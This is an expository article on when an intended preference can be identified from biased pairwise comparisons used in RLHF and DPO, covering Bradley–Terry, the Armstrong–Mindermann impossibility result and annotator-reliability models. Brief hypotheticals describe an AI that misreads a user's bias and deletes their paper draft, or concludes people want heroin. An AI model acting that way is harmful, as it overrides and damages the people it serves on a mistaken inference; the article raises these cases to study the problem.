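# When an intended preference can be identified from biased pairwise comparisons

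## What a comparison records and what it means to identify a preference

In pairwise comparison, a person looks at two items and says which is better. Psychologists and sports statisticians used this method long before AI developers adopted it to train language models. After its first training on large amounts of text, a language model can give many answers to the same prompt, some useful, some false or offensive. Developers want more of the good ones. People find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write down what makes an answer good, so developers ask annotators to compare pairs. But annotators' choices also respond to things the developer never meant to reward, such as length or agreement with the user. The problem of identification is whether anyone could infer the developer's intended preference from such choices, even with an unlimited number of them.

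*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected comparisons to train InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons. To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons labeled by only one contractor each. It then trained a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, to predict the contractors' choices. Finally, it used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers received higher numbers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

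Each record in a pairwise comparison dataset holds a prompt, a winner and a loser, but not how strongly the winner was preferred. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who picks apples over oranges and bananas over grapes. We can't tell from these two choices which preference is stronger. Estimating strength requires knowing how often people choose one answer over another, and a model that turns those frequencies into distances between answers.

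### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized in 1952. It gives every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a reward $r(x,y)$ and sets

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Put differently, the log-odds of preferring one answer to another equal the difference of their rewards.

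Suppose annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, A and B, and prefer A 73% of the time. The odds are 0.73 to 0.27, or about 2.7, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so A's reward is about 1 higher than B's. The rewards could be 1 and 0, or 11 and 10, because adding 10 to every reward doesn't change the differences between them or the resulting probabilities. If nobody has compared a third answer, C, with anything, its reward could be −5 or 50 and the data would look the same. If annotators then compare B with C and prefer B 73% of the time, C's reward is about 1 lower than B's. The model then implies that annotators would prefer A to C about 88% of the time, even though nobody has compared those two answers.

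A chain of comparisons is therefore enough to determine the difference in reward between two answers. The comparisons form a graph, with a dot for each answer and a line between any two that annotators have compared. According to the survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), if this graph is connected, the win probabilities determine all rewards up to one common constant. If it has separate parts, each part has its own constant.

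For language models, the comparison graph always splits into disconnected parts because annotators only compare answers to the same prompt. The rewards for each prompt's answers therefore include an arbitrary constant. This ambiguity is harmless. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt produce the same preference probabilities and the same best language model, since the model only chooses among answers to a given prompt. But a raw reward score is not an absolute grade, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, warns about reward models in general.

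Bradley–Terry sets the unit of reward by fixing in advance how noisy judgments are, which is why a 73% win rate means a reward gap of 1. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) instead lets the noise follow a normal distribution whose spread differs from answer to answer, and proves that comparisons alone then cannot determine the rewards. Determining them also requires information from outside the comparisons, called anchors, and two anchors suffice in that model. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) describes a related practical problem. A nearly even split may mean that two answers are about equally good, or that one is much worse in a way that a hurried reader will miss. Bradley–Terry treats both as a small difference in reward.

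Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, drops the separate reward model. It starts from the same goal as RLHF: make the expected reward high while keeping the language model close to a reference version of itself, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with a number $\beta$ setting the price of moving away. For any reward this goal has an exact solution,

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

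where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one answer's reward from another's. A developer can therefore put the language model's own probabilities into the Bradley–Terry formula and train on the comparisons directly. This does not change what can be identified, because DPO fits the same reward differences to the same records. Whatever the annotators wrongly favour goes into the language model without first passing through a separate reward model.

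### Perceived reward and intended reward

The reward that explains annotators' choices is the reward as they perceive it. Its relation to the one the developer wanted can be written as

$$\text{perceived reward} = \text{intended reward} + \text{bias}.$$

Suppose A is better than B by 0.5 on the intended scale, but B is longer, and its length adds 1.5 to the reward annotators perceive. B's perceived reward is then 1 higher than A's, so B wins 73% of the time. B would win just as often if it really were better by 1 and length had no effect. The equation covers biases toward features of an answer, such as its length. It doesn't cover a habit of picking the answer on the left, which depends on how the pair is laid out. A developer can keep that habit from favouring either answer by randomizing the order.

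"Intended" leaves open whose intention counts. Ouyang and colleagues put the question to themselves and listed several parties: the labelers who made the choices, the researchers who wrote their instructions, and the customers whose prompts they used. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, sorts the possible roles of an annotator. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They may supply evidence about some fact, including the fact of what a community thinks. Or they may hold a kind of authority, as a small legislature drawn from the public. Behind these roles stand at least three different quantities that a developer could be trying to learn:

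- what the developer's instructions ask for, so that an annotator who departs from them is simply wrong;
- what the annotator would judge on reflection, after taking in everything relevant (Xing's "deliberative reward" is of this kind, though it holds the developer's criterion fixed and removes only the inattention);
- the average utility of a population, where each person has their own rewards and the target is their mean.

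They can each put a different answer first on the same prompt. Suppose a user asks what to do about a stiff back. Answer A lists three exercises, B lists the same exercises and adds a referral to a doctor, and C explains at length how the spine works. The developer's guidelines require a referral on medical questions, which puts B first. The annotator is a physiotherapist and would on reflection choose A, because a stiff back needs no doctor. In the population, seven people in ten like A better than C by 1 unit, three in ten like C better than A by 4 units, and everyone finds the referral a small nuisance. The average difference between A and C is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so C comes first, even though most people prefer A to C.

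A taste for long explanations is a bias under the first target and part of the preference under the third, even though nobody in this story has made a mistake. What counts as a bias depends on the target. Real projects often leave the target vague. OpenAI's contractors prioritized helpfulness to the user when they labeled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness when they judged the finished models. Coyne argues that another of their instructions, to make sure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", leaves annotators unsure whether to apply company policy, community standards or personal judgment. If annotators settle that differently, the dataset mixes answers to several questions and has no single intended reward behind it.

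### What "identifiable" means

Suppose the analyst has unlimited comparisons and so knows the exact probability of every judgment the set-up can produce. Two explanations are observationally equivalent if they give all those judgments the same probabilities. A quantity is identifiable if every explanation that fits those probabilities and satisfies the assumptions gives it the same value. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, stress that identifiability is a property of the model of how people choose, not of the algorithm that learns from the choices. A larger network or a better optimizer therefore cannot make an unidentifiable quantity identifiable.

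More data of the same kind cannot make an unidentifiable preference identifiable. If A wins 73 of 100 comparisons with B, the true win rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 64% and 82%, and the reward gap between about 0.6 and 1.5. Another ten thousand comparisons would make both ranges much narrower, but they would not narrow the range of possible rewards for an answer that nobody has compared. A reward can also be identifiable but impossible to estimate well from a small sample. If A wins every comparison in the sample, the best-fitting reward for A is infinite, although a larger sample would give a precise, finite estimate. Econometricians treat the two problems separately, as in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020). They first determine what the full distribution of the data would reveal, then how well a finite sample approximates that distribution.

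Generic identifiability is one of two cases between full identification and none. A model is generically identifiable if identification fails only on a set of parameter values of measure zero, which a random draw would hit with probability zero. For example, suppose annotators with plenty of time prefer A to B with log-odds $d$, and hurry multiplies the log-odds by an unknown factor $k$. Comparisons under both conditions give $d$ and $kd$, and dividing the second by the first gives $k$, unless $d$ is exactly zero. In that case both conditions produce an even split and any $k$ fits. If $d is merely close to zero, $k$ is still identifiable, but estimating it takes a very large amount of data.

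A quantity is partially identified when the data and assumptions narrow it to a set of values but not to a single one. Suppose annotators perceive A as better than B by 1 unit, and the developer has good reason to believe that bias shifts this gap by at most 0.5 in either direction. The intended gap then lies between 0.5 and 1.5. Every value in that range puts A first, which may be all the developer needs. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats leftover ambiguity as harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in use. The free constant for each prompt is harmless by this test.

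Xing proves that if the bias is unrestricted, then for any rewards, some choice of bias for each pair reproduces the observed win rates exactly. Every positive result about identification therefore requires some restriction on the bias, and its usefulness depends on whether that restriction is true of the annotators.

### When no reward fits the comparisons

Bradley–Terry is itself such a restriction. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data instead. They define the conditional preference distribution: given that a prompt $x$ and the pair $y, y'$ turned up in the dataset, the probability that $y$ was the winner. Let $W$ be the probability of a record in which $y$ beats $y'$ on that prompt, and $L$ the probability of one in which $y$ loses to $y'$. Then

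$$\omega(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{W}{W + L}.$$

Unlimited data determine this quantity for every pair they contain, whatever process produced the choices. But a reward exists only if each answer can be assigned a positive number so that the odds for every pair equal the ratio of its two numbers. Equivalently, the log-odds must sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. In the example above, they are 1 from A to B, 1 from B to C, and −2 from C back to A, which sum to zero. If C instead beat A 73% of the time, the preferences would form a cycle, as in rock–paper–scissors. The sum would be 3, and no rewards could produce those odds.

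The condition always holds if, for each prompt, the winning answer is drawn from one distribution and the losing answer is drawn independently from another. This is the case when a developer generates "good" and "bad" answers with two separate models. The fitted reward is then the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the first model and its probability under the second. If the developer instead makes each good answer by editing the bad one, the two answers are no longer independent. Pukdee and colleagues take strong violations of this kind as a sign that Bradley–Terry may be the wrong model.

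Developers fit the Bradley–Terry model either way. The same paper proves that this gives them the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true win probabilities. Closeness is measured by average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another), with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. A simulation in the paper altered a set of preferences so that no reward could represent them but the closest reward stayed the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the fit came near that reward in both versions. Its predicted win rates were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the original preferences and 6.6 for the altered ones.

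The Bradley–Terry model that best fits the comparisons can still rank the answers incorrectly. Xing constructs a case in which A is truly best, B second and C last, and most annotators choose the better answer in every pair. In one version, A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time, because C's faults are much easier to see next to B. If all pairs are equally common, Bradley–Terry ranks answers by their total win rate, so B ranks first with 0.40 + 0.88 = 1.28, ahead of A with 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20. If annotators see A against B three times as often as either of the other pairs, A ranks first, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

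We can see in the data when a loop fails to close, but some biases leave every loop closed. A liking for a familiar format, for example, adds a fixed amount to each answer's reward, and these amounts cancel around every loop. Bradley–Terry can therefore fit the data perfectly and still recover the perceived reward rather than the intended one.

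## One judge whose errors are unknown

Suppose one person judges every pair of answers, and we know exactly how often they would choose each answer over the other. We assume nothing about how they err. They might be careful, hurried, biased towards long answers, or inclined to choose the answer they like less. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that we then can't learn anything about the person's preferences from their choices.

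Their theorem covers behaviour of any kind. It comes from inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to work out what someone wants from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into two parts. A reward $R$ gives a value to each action in each situation. A planner $p$ turns that reward into behaviour, and it contains all of the person's skill, false beliefs and biases. The behaviour, or policy $\pi$, is the planner applied to the reward:

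$$\pi = p(R).$$

The observer sees $\pi$ and wants to know $R$.

### Opposite preferences behind the same choices

For any behaviour $\pi$ and any reward, some planner produces $\pi$ from that reward. One such planner ignores the reward and always outputs $\pi$. Watching the person in more situations would not help, because the theorem already assumes the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Other ambiguities are milder. Doubling every reward changes no decision, and if we knew the person always acted optimally, we could rule out most wrong rewards by watching them in enough different environments.

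A planner that ignores its reward is an odd model of a person, but comparisons don't need anything so odd. Add to the Bradley–Terry model a number $\beta$ for how the judge responds to reward:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[R(y_1) - R(y_2)]\big).$$

A judge with $\beta = 1$ who values A at 1 more than B picks A 73% of the time. A judge with $\beta = -1$ who values B at 1 more than A also picks A 73% of the time, because the two minus signs cancel. More generally, a judge with reward $R$ who usually picks the answer they value more and a judge with reward $-R$ who usually picks the answer they value less choose with the same probabilities on every pair, so their comparisons cannot distinguish them. Bradley–Terry avoids this problem by assuming that the judge has $\beta = 1$.

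This can happen even when nobody is contrary, as in an example from Armstrong and Mindermann. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. Only one pair of cards would give Bob a better hand, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. Calling is rational in both cases, even though the two rewards are exact opposites for this hand. Watching her play another time, when she knows Bob's cards, would tell us which reward she has only if we assume that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

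Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem about corrupted reward signals to show that the possible damage is large. They measure the damage by regret, the gap between the best achievable value and the value actually achieved. However an AI acts, some reward that fits the person's behaviour makes its regret at least half of the worst possible regret.

### Does simplicity pick out the true pair?

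When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's second result is that this rule does not help here, even though the explanation that someone wants B but keeps picking A seems needlessly complicated.

They measure something's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a complete description of it (its Kolmogorov complexity). This length depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the true pair is simply named "0". They therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which a few basic operations, such as negating a reward or finding the highest-valued action, take little code.

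They first find a minimum. Anyone who has a planner and a reward can run one on the other and get the behaviour, which takes only a few more symbols. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Next they build three pairs that barely exceed this minimum, because each consists of the behaviour plus a few symbols:

- a reward of zero for everything, with a planner that outputs the behaviour regardless;
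- a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the action with the highest reward;
- the negative of that reward, with a planner that takes the action with the lowest reward.

They call these pairs degenerate. For our judge, one pair means that no answer is better than any other and the judge merely has habits, another that the judge never errs, and a third that the judge is always wrong. A developer who treats a fitted reward as the intended preference comes close to assuming that the judge never errs.

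Finally, they turn any pair into its opposite. Define $-p$ as the planner that flips the sign of a reward and then applies $p$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R),$$

and the flipping takes only a few symbols. Even if the true pair were among the simplest, a pair with exactly the opposite reward would be about as simple.

All of this is proved for a reasonable language. Occam's razor still fails if it counts a program's running time as well as its length, according to a proof sketch in the paper, although for two of the degenerate pairs the sketch requires a planner that can read the code of its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the true pair is clearly more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue that a true pair has to specify how biased the person is in every situation, including why irrelevant numbers sway people's bids for chocolate more than their bids for wine. They add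 that people disagree about which behaviour is rational, and that nobody has found a simple method for inferring preferences from behaviour.

A good objection to the conjecture is that the true pair might itself be the shortest program for the behaviour. People do have something like goals and ways of pursuing them, and their behaviour may be hard to describe more briefly in any other way. Each degenerate pair contains the behaviour, so it would then contain the true pair and be slightly longer, and a search that began with the shortest programs would reach the true pair first. The arguments for the conjecture show that the true pair is complex, but human behaviour is complex too, and only the difference in complexity matters. The reasoning behind the conjecture would also seem to undermine physics, where laws and initial conditions together produce the history of the universe. A law that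 ignores the initial conditions and just lists that history is degenerate in the same way, yet few people conclude that physicists should stop relying on simplicity.

One answer is that we can derive from the true pair both the person's behaviour and how far they fall short of their own goals in each situation. The true pair must therefore be longer, unless there is a simple way to work out those shortfalls from the behaviour. Nobody has found such a way, which I take to be weak evidence that the true pair is longer.

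If the true pair were the shortest program for the behaviour, we could recover the pair by finding that program and splitting it in two. But no algorithm can find shortest programs in general, so we can conclude little from the lack of a working method.

The sign is a harder problem for the objection, because reversing it may not lengthen the program that describes a judge of pairs. Defenders of the razor can point out that "about as simple" is not "equally simple". If each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. But "first reward minus second" takes as many symbols as "second minus first", and a table of rewards is as long as a table of their negatives. Any remaining difference depends on details of the programming language, which are no evidence about what the judge wants.

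The comparison with physics also fails here. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a later forum post by one of the paper's two authors, imagines invisible angels who push every particle exactly as general relativity requires. This theory makes the same predictions as Einstein's, so we can predict equally well with either. Two explanations of a person can also make the same predictions, but an AI that serves $R$ will do the opposite of one that serves $-R$. A commenter on the post gives a less extreme case. We might think that a coffee drinker would rather drink less but can't wake up without it. By similar reasoning, an AI might think that people want heroin and that not trying it is their mistake.

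The objection succeeds against the conjecture, because nobody has shown that the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. But it doesn't show that Occam's razor is sufficient, and it doesn't determine the sign of the reward.

### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the missing ingredient is normative assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observing behaviour cannot supply these assumptions. They see this as a case of David Hume's point that facts alone never establish what ought to be. People routinely agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, so they must already share many of these assumptions.

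In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) compare normative assumptions to labelled examples in machine learning. One assumption they give is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Another is that moral values matter more than tastes. They think a full list would be far too long to write by hand, and they note that programmers may add such assumptions without noticing when they correct "obvious" errors in data. Economists usually rely on a much stronger assumption. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys research that assumes people maximize their expected reward given their beliefs.

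For comparisons, assuming that the judge picks the better answer more often than the worse one determines the sign, but it doesn't rule out other biases. A judge who is right about most pairs may still choose the longer answer whenever the shorter one is only slightly better. An anchor, such as a pair whose better answer the developer already knows, can also determine the sign, and having several annotators changes the problem.

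### Assuming a particular bias

A stronger approach is to specify how the person errs and leave only a few numbers open. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, a form of impatience in which a reward $d$ steps away counts for only

$$\frac{1}{1+kd}$$

of its value. Such a person takes \$100 today over \$110 tomorrow, but prefers \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30. A "naive" person does not foresee this change of mind. A "sophisticated" person foresees it and plans around it.

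Their model jointly infers a person's preferences, beliefs, impatience $k$, type and level of random error from the person's route through a small town to a place to eat. In one example, the person eats at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian cafe once, after a detour that avoids passing a donut shop. A model without impatience infers that the person prefers donuts and treats the detour as noise. Evans and colleagues' model gives a 59% probability that the person prefers the cafe, because the detour makes sense for someone avoiding temptation.

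The restriction helps because the same bias has to account for every trip. The model's random error also ranges only from pure chance to perfect maximization, which excludes by assumption a person who seeks out the worse option. Even so, several explanations often fit when there were only a few trips.

Evans and colleagues then showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54% thought that the person preferred the cafe. The margin of error was 7 points, so the result is compatible with an even split. In another of their experiments, 120 people who had already seen evidence that the person liked the cafe gave their highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. The person in these experiments was fictional and had no real preferences to check the answers against. The experiments test whether people reason as the model does, but they can't show that the people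 or the model are right about anyone's preferences.

An AI that makes a wrong assumption about the bias can infer the wrong preference and act on it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month early and still misses the deadline, having underestimated the work. An AI that assumes hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives an example closer to pairwise comparison. If a shopper could not properly evaluate the cheaper of two packages, a robot that doesn't realize this will learn that the shopper values flashy packaging.

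Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, used simulated people with known rewards to measure how much wrong assumptions about bias harm reward inference. Treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy could be worse than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the initial guess. Assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength still did better than assuming noise. When the bias was modelled correctly, biased behaviour could reveal more about a person's rewards than rational behaviour. In their driving example, a rational driver behaves the same way whether they like high or low speed, while a shortsighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake.

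Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that with unlimited data, a wrong model of the person is harmless exactly when the person behaves as the model would predict for some reward equivalent to their true one. Suppose two rewards are equivalent when they rank answers the same way. If a judge is twice as noisy as Bradley–Terry assumes, every fitted reward gap is half its true size, but the ranking is still correct. A bias toward longer answers does harm whenever it changes the ranking.

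Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a tiny error in the model of the human can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. Their construction places the model error on exactly the actions that the observer saw. Under a smoothness condition, they prove that the expected reward error is at most proportional to the model error. In a test with a moon-landing game and 10 human players, a more accurate model of the players gave a more accurate reward. But Hong and colleagues assume that a correct model would identify the reward, which Armstrong and Mindermann show to be impossible without assumptions.

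### Learning the bias from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn the planner instead. They simulated people with several biases moving around small grid maps, and assumed that a person plans in the same way on similar maps. This assumption alone is not enough, because the opposite pair of planner and reward still fits. They therefore also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer knows the true reward on some of the maps. They built in the first of these by initially training the network to imitate an optimal planner.

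Each method's score was the share of the maximum reward that an optimal planner would collect if it used the inferred reward. The method that assumed an optimal person scored 67% on average, and the one that assumed a noisy person scored 80%. Learning the planner scored 86% with the near-optimal start and 90% with some known rewards. Without either, the same joint training scored 2.6%. Yet that version predicted behaviour better. On new maps, it correctly predicted 72% of an optimal person's actions, compared with 64% for the version with the near-optimal start. A developer who chose between these two versions by predictive accuracy would have picked the one that scored 2.6%.

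Most later work keeps some restriction. For simulated comparisons by a shortsighted judge, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) finds that estimating a single number for the judge's rationality gives a better learned reward than fixing that number at 1. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) recovers what simulated agents fail to pay attention to, but assumes their reward is known. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) assumes the person is still learning what they like.

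Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a user who chooses repeatedly between options and learns from the results. The user sees a success as a success with probability $u$ and mistakes a failure for a success with probability $v$. An option that really succeeds with probability $\mu$ then appears to succeed with probability

$$\nu = u\mu + v(1-\mu).$$

Biechy and colleagues prove that this user acts exactly like an unbiased user whose options really succeed at the rates $\nu$, so an observer who sees only the choices can't detect the bias, however long they watch. With $u = 0.2$ and $v = 0.9$, options that succeed 80% and 40% of the time appear to succeed 34% and 62% of the time, and the user comes to favour the worse one.

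For some forms of bias, the observer can do better by intervening. Suppose the user may have a strong confirmation bias, which makes them discount failures of an option they already trust. The observer can make that option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user will abandon it, while a biased user will keep choosing it. If the user trusted the option enough at the start, a long enough run of failures distinguishes the two as reliably as the observer likes. The test can fail for a fixed bias, for instance when $v = 0$, because the user then recognizes every failure and abandons the option just as an unbiased user would. Whether an observer could detect confirmation bias from choices alone, without intervening, is an open question.

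## Careless and contrary annotators

Even unlimited choices by one judge cannot determine the sign of the reward if the judge's errors are unknown. With several annotators judging the same pairs, a developer can also measure how often they agree. Suppose that one answer in every pair is better according to the developer's instructions, and that the intended preference is for that answer. Most annotators usually find the better answer, careless ones often vote at random, and contrary ones vote for the worse answer more often than not. If their errors are independent, any agreement beyond chance must come from which answer is better, because that is the only thing they all respond to.

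### The Dawid–Skene model

Dawid and Skene built a statistical model on this idea in 1979, using medical records in which several clinicians assessed the same patients and nobody knew the patients' true condition. In their latent class model, each item belongs to one of a few classes, but nobody observes which one. For comparisons, the classes are "the left answer is better" and "the right answer is better". Each annotator has a confusion matrix, a table with the probability of each vote in each class. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing Quality* (2018) calls the model "one-coin" if an annotator is equally accurate in both classes and "two-coin" if the two accuracies can differ. The key assumption, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), is conditional independence, which means that once we know the true class, knowing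 one annotator's vote doesn't help us predict another's.

Dawid and Skene fitted the model with the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm. It starts with a guess about which answers are better, estimates each annotator's accuracy from that guess, uses those accuracies to improve the guess, and repeats. The algorithm finds a good fit but doesn't show whether different accuracies would fit equally well.

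### Three annotators

Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, answer that question for the one-coin model with balanced classes, where the left answer is better in half of the pairs. Code a vote for the left answer as +1 and a vote for the right answer as −1. Give annotator $i$ a reliability $\theta_i$ equal to twice their accuracy minus one, so that a perfect annotator has 1, a coin-flipper 0, and someone who is always wrong −1. Independent errors then make the correlation between two annotators' votes the product of their reliabilities, and three such products return each reliability:

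$$C_{ij} = \theta_i\theta_j, \qquad \theta_k^2 = \frac{C_{ik}\,C_{jk}}{C_{ij}}.$$

Suppose three annotators have accuracies of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Their reliabilities are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, so their pairwise correlations are 0.24, 0.12 and 0.08. A developer who sees only the votes can compute 0.24 × 0.12 / 0.08 = 0.36. The square root, 0.6, is the first annotator's reliability, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.8. The same calculation gives reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.2 for the other two.

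Two annotators would not be enough to determine their accuracies, because a correlation of 0.24 between their answers fits accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7, but also 0.9 and 0.65. Adding a third annotator who flips a coin doesn't help, because their answers have zero correlation with everyone else's.

The square root can be positive or negative. Reliabilities of −0.6, −0.4 and −0.2 produce the same three correlations, and they describe a group of contrary annotators who are right 20%, 30% and 40% of the time. The correlations leave only the sign of the whole group undetermined. If just the third annotator were contrary, with an accuracy of 0.4, the correlations would be 0.24, −0.12 and −0.08, and the negative signs would show that this annotator differs from the other two.

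Bonald and Combes settle the common sign by assuming that the reliabilities add up to more than zero, which means that the annotators' average accuracy is above 50%. They prove that every reliability is then identifiable if at least three annotators have nonzero reliability. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) lists other common assumptions, such as that no worker does worse than chance, or that one particular worker doesn't. No number of votes can confirm any of these assumptions about the annotators. But independent errors leave only the common sign undetermined, whereas the ambiguity with a single judge is unlimited.

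The formula also assumes that the left answer is better in half the pairs. According to *StackingNet*, which applies the same reasoning to groups of AI models, imbalance multiplies the covariance between two voters by $1-b^2$, where $b$ is the difference between the two classes' shares (here, pairs where the left answer is better and pairs where the right one is). If the left answer were better in 80% of pairs, $b$ would be 0.6, and using covariances in the formula would give our best annotator a reliability of 0.48 instead of 0.6. A developer can prevent this by randomizing which answer appears on the left.

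### Kruskal's condition

Without balance, or with two-coin annotators, pairwise correlations are no longer enough, but the full pattern of three annotators' votes can be. Three annotators can vote in eight ways, which gives seven independent frequencies. This matches the number of unknowns: the share of pairs in which the left answer is better, and two accuracies for each annotator. Two annotators give only three independent frequencies for five unknowns.

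Having at least as many independent frequencies as unknowns does not prove that a model's parameters can be identified. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) cites a model with three classes and four yes-or-no variables. It has 14 unknowns and 15 independent frequencies, but infinitely many parameter values still fit those frequencies.

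What they use instead is a theorem by Joseph Kruskal about three-way tables. Write each annotator's confusion matrix with one row per class. Its Kruskal rank is the largest number $I$ such that any $I$ of its rows are linearly independent. If there are $r$ classes and the three ranks satisfy

$$I_1 + I_2 + I_3 \ge 2r + 2,$$

then the votes determine the share of each class and all three confusion matrices, up to the names of the classes. With two classes the right-hand side is 6 and no rank can exceed 2, so every annotator needs a rank of 2. This simply means that each of them votes differently when the left answer is better than when the right one is. The freedom to swap the classes' names is the common sign again.

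When there are more than three annotators, Allman and colleagues sort them into three groups and treat each group's combined votes as one "view". The views must be independent within each class. They prove that $r$ classes are generically identifiable from yes-or-no votes if there are at least $2\lceil \log_2 r\rceil + 1$ annotators, which is three for two classes and five for four. The developer must know the number of classes in advance.

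If we know the annotators' accuracies, the best way to combine their votes is to weight each one by the log-odds that its annotator is right. For our three annotators the weights are 1.39, 0.85 and 0.41. The first is larger than the other two together, so the best rule always follows the most accurate annotator. That rule is right 80% of the time, compared with 78.8% for a simple majority, so even with known accuracies we can't always tell which answer is better.

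Weak annotators also increase the number of pairs needed for a precise estimate. Bonald and Combes prove that this number grows with the inverse fourth power of a typical reliability. If every annotator were half as reliable, the developer would need roughly sixteen times as many pairs for the same precision.

### Learning rewards and reliability together

Dawid–Skene needs several votes on the same pair, but OpenAI collected only one vote for most of the InstructGPT comparisons. The model also assumes that annotators err as often on obvious pairs as on close ones, and it doesn't produce rewards.

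Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, published in August, combine worker reliability with the Bradley–Terry model. Each worker $s$ has a competency $\beta_s$ between −1 and 1, which multiplies the reward gap. If comparison $i$ has winner $w_i$, loser $l_i$ and worker $s_i$, the likelihood of the data is

$$\prod_i \sigma\big(\beta_{s_i}(r_{w_i} - r_{l_i})\big).$$

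This is the single judge's formula from earlier, with a separate competency $\beta$ for each worker. An item's reward enters all of its comparisons, so workers no longer have to judge the same pairs, as long as the items they judge are linked. If one worker's log-odds for A over B are 1 and another's are 0.5, the first is twice as competent. But doubling every reward and halving every competency leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so Shejole and colleagues fix the scale by setting the rewards' root-mean-square to 1. As with the single judge, the data don't determine the sign, so someone still has to assume that the workers are right on balance.

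Their algorithm, BoRaEM, is a version of EM. They prove that each round raises the likelihood and that the sequence converges to a stationary point, where small changes no longer help. They also bound how far each round's solution can be from the best one for that round. Neither result guarantees that the algorithm finds the true rewards.

The conditions for the bound are strict. Rewards must lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so even a perfect worker would pick the better item at most 55% of the time. Rewards with a root-mean-square of 1 cannot all fall in this range. The number of comparisons must also grow with the number of workers times the number of items. In the larger of the paper's two real datasets, that product is about 37 million, but there are only 250,249 comparisons.

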